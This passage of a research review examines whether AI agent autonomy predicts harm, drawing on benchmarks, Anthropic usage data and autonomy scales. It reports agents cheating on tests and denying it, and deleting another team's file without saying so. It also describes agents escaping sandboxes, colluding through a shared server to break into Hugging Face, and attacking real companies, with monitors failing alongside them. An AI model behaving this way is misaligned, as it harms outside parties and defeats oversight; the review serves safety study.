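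Newer results vary much more. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four OpenAI models 50 harmful chemistry requests, such as how to make a compound more toxic. They ran each model alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific work. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer. The table shows how many percentage points each harness added to that rate when the researchers made the requests directly, without any trick.

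| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers to 2% of requests. Running it in the DrugAgent harness multiplied that rate by 36, while running it in STELLA left the rate unchanged. No harness raised the rate for GPT-6 Luna. The effect of turning a chatbot into an agent on harmful compliance therefore depends on both the harness and the model.

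We also cannot attribute the increases to autonomy alone, because a harness changes a model's instructions, background information and tools as well as the number of steps it takes, and Lee and colleagues do not know which change matters. They measured harmful answers, not actual harm to people.

### Permissions

Two studies investigate whether agents use more action authority than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines whether they pick powerful tools when weaker ones would do. For instance, an agent might use an administrator's tool to read a file that any user can open.

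*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling agents how much power each tool carries cut premature use of overly powerful tools by half to two-thirds in the larger models. But most models mainly tried the standard tools first and then used the powerful ones anyway. A firm that wants to keep an agent from using a tool would do better to withhold it than to label it.

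Neither study compares how much damage agents do with narrow versus broad permissions. This experiment would be useful because developers can change permissions without changing how much a person supervises the agent.

### Longer tasks

Agents also differ in how long they work between checks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has data on how success depends on task length, measured by how long a person would need. It summarises each model by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

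*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation for METR's results. If an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human working time, its success rate has a half-life, meaning that it halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. In this model, as in the repeated-steps formula, agents fail longer tasks more often only because those tasks offer more chances to fail.

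The constant rate fitted METR's data fairly well. It predicts that the 80% success horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. His curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one fewer parameter, but he did not run a formal statistical comparison.

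People did better on long tasks than expected from a constant failure rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so their success rate at 12 hours should have been about 6%, but it was over 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data mix people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, describes how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the success rates these values imply for workers with the same 50% horizon.

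| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Ruiqi Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't establish that agents become more reliable per minute the longer they work on a task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose agents have a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, and that half of all tasks are hard. Average success is then 70% for one-hour tasks, 53% for two-hour tasks and 43% for three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it is constant within every task.

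Running the same task repeatedly provides the missing information. Two runs of a one-hour task contain as much work as one run of a two-hour task. If the failure rate is constant, two successes in a row should be as likely as one success on the longer task. If two successes are more likely, the failure rate rises as tasks get longer.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. No model showed a clearly falling rate in any of the main analyses. In METR's older data, all five of the strongest models showed a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer data, only three of five did. When he used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

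Zhao's estimates imply that, for the middle model in the newer data, doubling a task's length multiplies the failure rate per minute by about 1.4. The figure is about 1.2 for tasks timed with people and 1.0 for tasks whose length METR only estimated. A constant ratio above 1 for each doubling would be a form of multiplicative growth. However, a Weibull curve has a constant ratio by definition, so the data do not show that the ratio stays the same from one doubling to the next.

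A rising rate could also have other causes. Long tasks may be harder per minute from the start, even if agents don't make more mistakes as they go. Runs of the same task might share a fault, which would make two successes in a row more common and make the rate appear to rise when it does not. Researchers could separate these explanations by stopping the same task at several lengths, but METR's data do not allow this.

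### Failing a task and causing harm

METR recorded whether an agent completed a task but not whether it did any damage. An agent may fail to finish a program without harming anyone, or may delete something important while completing one. Zhang and colleagues therefore judged completion and overreach separately, and found overreach in both completed and failed runs.

Agents can even need to cheat to succeed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating, for example by looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. A measure of task failure would count the cheated passes as successes. If failures rise with task length, harm may rise too, but researchers would have to measure harm separately to find out.

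### One agent or several

Errors might spread when agents work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared one agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents work separately and a program joins their results without checking them. In a decentralised group, the agents debate with one another. In a centralised group, a lead agent assigns work and checks it. A hybrid group has both a lead agent and direct contact between members.

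The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, group and task type. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and programming. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget. The third column below is calculated from the average completion rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | Error amplification in the work logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
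| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced, with a single agent set at 1. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks. Kim and colleagues put the increase in task failures at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what the average completion rates imply. The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret for independent agents, which exchange no messages and had no coordination failures in the paper's breakdown of errors. The measure also did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of the groups.

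The type of task mattered more than the average suggests. Centralised groups completed 63.1% of financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for one agent, because members could research different parts of a question at once. In a planning game based on Minecraft, independent groups completed 17.0% of tasks, compared with 56.8% for one agent. A single agent could make an item there in three steps, so dividing up the work wasted the budget. The failure rate for groups was 0.57 times that of one agent in the financial tasks and 1.9 times in the planning game.

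All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer designs may limit the spread of errors. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a design, tested with up to 128 agents, in which no agent has to wait for another. Seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without an eighth that always failed. But the faulty agent published nothing, so it could not mislead the others. A plausible wrong answer might do more damage.

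Kim and colleagues' study is more useful as evidence about automated checks than about autonomy. No person supervised any of the arrangements they tested, so those with more agents were not necessarily more autonomous.

### How much varies at the same autonomy

Models can behave very differently when they have the same freedom to act. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

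OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, about 79 times as often. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so two models from the same company differed almost eightfold.

Other tests found a smaller spread. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated when the UK government's AI Security Institute ran them on hacking exercises. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute attributes cheating largely to how developers train a model, not just to what it can do.

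Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. Kouremetis found that the strictest of three prompts, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt, and some cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own systems.

In *SEAM* (2026), agents operated a computer where the sign of danger appeared only on the screen. Adding one sentence about the danger to the user's instruction reduced the rate of harmful actions by 16 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents had the same autonomy with and without that sentence.

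The table compares these differences with the measured effects of autonomy.

| Comparison | Did autonomy change? | Bad outcome | Ratio | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as an agent and in chat | Yes | Harmful request not refused | 1.8 | *AgentHarm* |
| GPT-5.2 in five harnesses and alone | Yes | Harmful answer | 1 to 36 | Lee and colleagues |
| Agent did not consult the user, or did | Yes | Overreaching run | 1.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
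| No approval and approval of every action | Yes | Overreaching action | 2.5 | Yan |
| Highest and lowest of 20 models | No | Cheating run | 79 | Gray Swan |
| Highest and lowest of 5 models | No | Cheating run | 1.8 | UK institute, in 茄子 |
| Mildest and strictest prompt | No | Cheating run | 3.9 | Kouremetis |

The comparison somewhat understates the relative effect of autonomy, because the gap between the best and worst of 20 models will usually be larger than an average effect. The ratio of 79 is also imprecise, since a rate of 0.8% may represent very few runs. Still, swapping the model or rewriting its instructions can change behaviour as much as most measured changes in autonomy do.

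### Consistency

Agents with the same average success rate may fail now and then on every task or always on the same ones. METR's data suggest mostly the second. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Another analysis he cites found that tasks had to be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row than for it to have a 50% chance of succeeding once.

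Consistent failures are easier to predict but can cause more trouble when many people use the same agent. If a model always fails on one type of job, every copy given that type of job will fail. Running the agent a second time to check its work would not catch this kind of error, known as a common-cause failure.

Models are less consistent from one safety test to another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compares how twelve models rank on four tests. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. A model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios may therefore do badly on a test of hidden malicious instructions.

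### What tests miss

Most tests deliberately include a temptation or a hazard, so their rates do not apply to ordinary work. For example, the 19.2% overreach rate comes from tasks that the researchers designed to provoke overreach. The effect of autonomy could also be larger or smaller where temptations are rare.

The stakes are usually artificial too. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the worry that such a model would do worse damage where more is at stake. A little evidence suggests that agents don't become much more careful when their actions could cause harm. Zhang and colleagues compared matched tasks and found that agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, though the harm was simulated.

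A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or take more risks because its actions appear to have no real consequences. This would distort the ratio of risks between two levels of autonomy unless it changed the risk by the same factor at both. The factor could differ if, for example, frequent approval requests at one level indicated to the agent that somebody was watching.

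Researchers may also miss bad behaviour even when they see traces of it. Most of the models in the UK tests did not admit to cheating when asked, and reading their reasoning did not reveal every case. Tests that rely on an agent's own account would therefore undercount cheating.

The largest gap in these tests is that most don't measure severity. They count a run as bad or not bad, so reading an answer file may count the same as deleting another team's work. They are also too small to detect rare disasters. If an agent does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of harmful runs could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million.

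## Software agents in use: usage data and incidents

Companies that sell agents can see millions of ordinary actions that controlled tests leave out. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures from its logs. The same year, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several cases in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### Scores for a million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Claude. Anthropic had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could do substantial harm. The autonomy score was low if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if it seemed to be working independently.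 Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores for each group.

| Activity | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Installing fixes on live websites | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
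| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Agents acted with far more autonomy when checking computer systems than when moving chemicals, but a mistake with the chemicals would be much more serious. The last activity scores high on both autonomy and risk, although Anthropic believes that many of those calls came from security tests. Few groups combined high autonomy with high risk.

The post gives no correlation between the two scores. Across the ten groups it lists by name, the correlation is about −0.5. This figure is misleading because Anthropic picked those ten for scoring especially high on one measure or the other, and leaving out activities that score low on both could by itself produce a negative correlation.

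Claude's risk score is also closer to severity than to risk, because it rates how bad a mistake would be and not how likely one is. Anthropic treats the scores as comparative, so we can't calculate a risk ratio from them.

Autonomous actions could also look safe because of how people choose tasks, even if autonomy made every task riskier. People often leave an agent to work alone on jobs where mistakes would do little harm, while a chemist may direct every movement of a flask because its contents are dangerous. But people don't always supervise demanding work most closely. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because a person can't easily approve every step of a long job.

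80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. This share doesn't measure harm, because an email to a customer is irreversible but usually harmless, and an agent can do damage by changing a setting that somebody later changes back.

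Using a model as the judge adds uncertainty. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which accompanies a later study, warns that Claude sometimes assumes the worst and overstates safety problems when it summarizes conversations. If Claude exaggerated all risks equally, the ranking of activities would still be correct. The error would matter more if Claude rated an action as riskier because the agent had acted alone, since some of the link between autonomy and risk would then come from how Claude rates actions.

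The study also covers only one company's models, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic had to look at each call in isolation, so it could not detect harm that builds up over a series of innocent-looking actions. It could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated.

### How people's supervision changes

Anthropic analyzed whole sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

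Interruptions are a poor measure of danger, for much the same reasons that disengagements are in self-driving cars. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% of cases they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who interrupts more often could be more alert or attempting harder work.

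Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests people can supervise less and still get better results, at least when the agent is improving and the users are experts. However, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and a successful session can still do harm.

### Human approval against an automatic check

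Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is the closest thing to field data on harm under different kinds of supervision. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action by default. In auto mode, a second AI system checks actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems.

Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, or 0.38 times the manual rate.

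This is not a risk ratio, because Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its system flagged in each mode. If the system flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have a higher rate of harmful sessions overall. Users also chose their mode, so the tasks may have differed between modes. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for sessions with no checks at all, although 25% of interactive sessions start that way.

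An experiment suggests why manual approval did badly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced an approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits Bainbridge's argument about attention.

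The table shows how much the number of bad actions would grow if a developer removed each check without replacing it. It includes Yan's experiment for comparison.

| Check removed | Bad actions it stops | Increase after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 1.05 times |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 1.2 times |
| Participants in Yan's experiment | 60% | 2.5 times |
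| Auto mode | 89% | 9 times |

If autonomy is measured only by human approval, removing any of the first three checks is the same step, but the increase ranges from 5% to 150%. Removing auto mode would have the largest effect but wouldn't count as a step, because no person was approving actions in the first place.

The two checks in Anthropic's experiment also tended to miss the same commands. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so adding a person would have reduced the number of missed commands by about 5%. If the checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16.

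Real users may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects. Users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, but most of those actions are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, so one request at the right moment may get more attention than dozens of small ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

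### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared server that supplied software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

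Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their work. They wrongly believed the scoring included a check on how they had found their answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that most of them already had an answer that would have passed, so the break-in gained them nothing.

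According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their participation figures are therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of why nobody stopped them.

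### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own security tests and found similar behaviour on a smaller scale. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases, and a later assessment added a fourth.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it |
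| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The four cases involved seven runs, because four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Each run was active for about 10 to 34 hours. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open.

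Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' output had described the targets as simulated. It later concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with stronger signs that the targets were real, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attacks were unauthorised.

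### What caused the break-ins

**A lack of supervision** prolonged the incidents and probably made them more harmful. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop it. OpenAI shut down the affected server on 5 July after an outage, then resumed testing two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in about a week after it happened.

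In these failures, people had information but did not understand it or did not act on it. Approving every action would have been impractical with tens of thousands of agents, but stopping the run in June would have required only one decision. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by Governance Intelligence, objects to calling the agents rogue because people had chosen to switch off the safeguards.

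**Network access** determined what the agents could damage. Anthropic believes that its four cases would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. OpenAI had restricted its agents' access, but the agents found flaws that let them bypass the restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

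**Model behaviour** varied greatly even when supervision did not. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and surrounding software could reduce attacks on infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate in the original kind of test. This difference of more than a hundredfold is much larger than the ratios from removing human approval.

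The agents' behavior also varied with the task. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI attributes this to the agents' persistence. It also found that the models' training had rewarded some earlier cheating.

Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board. This is the incident's clearest link between harm and one kind of autonomy, how long an agent works between checks. But a longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong even if the danger per step stays the same, and the longer runs may also have involved harder tasks.

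The danger per step probably rose in this case. An agent that obtained one password could use it to reach a system that held others, so later actions could do more damage than earlier ones. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a similar argument by Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois. Alabi says that a long task can create new risk as the agent gains capabilities, and that the risk should be reassessed each time this happens. The incident shows that harm can accelerate during a run, as in the earlier example where one mistake made later ones more likely, but it does not establish a typical rate.

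**Many copies acting together** made the OpenAI incident much larger. When one agent found a weakness, hundreds of others could use it the same day. Agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also influenced one another's judgement. In one exchange, an agent recognised that it should not harm an outside company and paused, until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

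Anthropic's agents were not working together, so a break-in doesn't require a group of agents. But if copies can communicate, hundreds of them may fail at once, much as many of Waymo's cars stopped at the same time during the San Francisco power cut.

Automatic monitors can share a weakness with the agents they watch. In Anthropic's tests, some new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. This is another common-cause failure. The check used in auto mode would have blocked two of the three cases Anthropic studied in depth.

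### Why incident counts give no rate

Public lists such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect cases of harm or near harm involving AI, largely from news reports. They can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often, because nobody reports the much larger number of uneventful sessions to them.

Growth in use alone can increase the number of incidents, as it did with crashes of Tesla's driverless cars. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study.

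It is also unclear how to count incidents. The Hugging Face break-in could be counted as one incident or 700, and Anthropic's cases as four or seven. The agents in the break-in were sharing messages, so treating it as 700 separate failures would greatly exaggerate the precision of any estimate.

Even when the number of harmful runs is clear, their rate can depend heavily on which runs are counted in the total. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a security test, and found six harmful runs, or about 1 in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts did not come from security tests with an open connection.

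The share of agents that joined the attack in OpenAI's incident is also uncertain. "Tens of thousands" of agents could mean 20,000 or 90,000, which would make the share 3.5% or 0.8%. Neither figure would apply to a customer's coding agent, which has different tasks and more safeguards.

Companies that look harder will find more incidents. Anthropic discovered its fourth case, from January, only in August, while preparing files for METR. A company that never searched its logs would appear safer. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Standard logs would reduce the bias from uneven searching but would still need to record exposure.

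Suppose that a quarter of sessions run without any checks and that these account for half of all harmful sessions. The rate of harm without checks would then be three times the rate in other sessions. An analyst who knew only that half of harmful sessions ran without checks could not tell whether unchecked agents were more dangerous than others, less dangerous or about the same.

### Steady growth or severe outliers

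The field data describe many low-stakes actions and a few severe outliers. They do not show risk rising steadily with each level of autonomy, but they can't rule it out, because no company has published rates of harm for three or more levels. The known break-ins all came from highly autonomous agents during security tests in which developers had removed the usual safeguards. A customer's agent may be just as autonomous but much less dangerous.

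Outliers also make averages less informative. On Anthropic's scale, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10, but both count equally in the share of sessions with serious harm, so that share could fall while total damage rose. At Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across a large computing cluster, which would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but one such action could do more damage than thousands of minor mistakes.

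People use Claude Code with manual approval, with auto mode and with no checks, so Anthropic could already provide a better test. It could publish the number of harmful actions per million under each arrangement, grouped by severity and kind of task. Because users choose the arrangement themselves, Anthropic would need to assign it at random on low-stakes work to measure how much of the difference came from supervision.

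## Whether autonomy levels predict the risk of a software agent

A firm has to judge an agent's risk before using it, usually without the kind of logs that Anthropic and OpenAI hold. Autonomy levels are a common shortcut, because anyone who knows how an agent is set up can assign one. Levels are useful for forecasting risk only if agents at higher levels do more harm, and researchers have hardly tested whether they do.

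### What the scales rank

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collected four autonomy scales, which rank different things.

| Scale | What it ranks | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | User directs the work | User watches and can only switch the agent off |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the system does without direction | System acts only as told | System does everything without oversight |
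| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Tool for routine subtasks | Fully autonomous AI |
| OECD | Who decides whether an action goes ahead | AI recommends, human decides | AI acts without human involvement |

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang name five levels after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who runs the work and asks the agent for help. At level 2, a collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. At level 3, the agent leads and a consultant gives feedback. At level 4, an approver signs off on important actions or supplies a missing password. At level 5, an observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

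Some words have opposite meanings on different autonomy scales. On the Morris scale, the "consultant" at level 2 is the AI, which helps only when asked. On the scale from Feng and colleagues, the "consultant" at level 3 is the user, and the agent is in charge. "Collaborator" is level 3 on the Morris scale and level 2 on the Feng scale.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the SAE levels of driving automation to rate an agent's autonomy from 0 to 5. They also rate its efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can do). The efficacy rating combines the size of an agent's effects with the environment it acts in. An agent that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. An agent with minor effects gets 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions,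 and 3 in the physical world.

Software agents don't fit neatly into this scheme. For example, a bank transfer moves no physical object, but it also doesn't need a person to carry it out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a 3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an older Anthropic model) with tools because it works mainly through people but can also act directly on other computer systems.

Other scales rank agents more by ability than by freedom. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* ranks an agent higher as it gains memory, planning and the ability to learn from its own failures. The top level also requires alignment with human values, so a system that worked alone for months towards a harmful goal would not qualify. The new threats the survey lists at each level come from reasoning about what such an agent could do. The scale is therefore based on the assumption that risk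 rises with autonomy, so it cannot be evidence that risk does.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assessed autonomy by reading an agent's code instead of running the agent. They scored five features as low, middle or high autonomy. Two affect the agent's impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: whether exchanges between agents have a limit, how often the agents consult a person, and what records they leave. Reading code is inexpensive and can't cause an accident, but it misses behaviour that appears only in use.

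### One agent at several ranks

An agent's autonomy rank depends heavily on the scale used, as a case involving OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, shows. A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs near his home, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 incidents, which it sorts into low and high autonomy. An incident counts as low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead.

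| Scale | Rank | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 2 of 5 | Their rating of Operator |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3, on a scale from 0 to 5 | Their rating of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with browser tools, a similar agent |
| OECD | 3 or 4 of 4 | Inferred from the purchase, which nobody approved |
| Wang and colleagues | High, the upper of two bands | Their rating of the egg purchase |

Feng and colleagues rate Operator low based on the product's design, while Wang and colleagues rate it high based on what people were doing when it went wrong. Both approaches are reasonable, but only a design-based rating can be made before anything has gone wrong.

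Autonomy scales can differ in the order they put agents in, not just in the numbers they assign. Cihon and colleagues rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. GPT-Academic can run any code on an unprotected computer but always consults its user. AutoTx has only preset tools and runs in a protected container, but never consults its user. AutoTx is more autonomous on a scale based on human involvement, while GPT-Academic is more autonomous on a scale based on what the agent can do.

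### What a test of prediction needs

Predictive validity is how well a rating given in advance forecasts the harm that follows. A study would have to meet four requirements to show that autonomy levels have predictive validity.

**Raters must agree on autonomy levels.** Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. The three raters in the AutoGen study reached 0.65 for how often an agent consults people but only 0.30 for the actions it can take, partly because developers add custom tools that are hard to trace in the code. Wang and colleagues reached 0.95 for autonomy when two of them independently rated 139 incidents, but they used only two bands, which is too few to test for multiplicative growth.

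More levels would require finer judgements. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several searches. The answer may depend on what each click does.

Researchers must rate an agent's autonomy before they know what harm it caused, because knowing that an agent wiped a database may lead them to rate it as more autonomous. Using descriptions written before any harm would avoid this bias. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), for example, describes 30 widely used agents under headings that include autonomy and control. Researchers could rate those agents now and compare the ratings with later incidents, although 30 agents may be too few to detect differences in rare harms.

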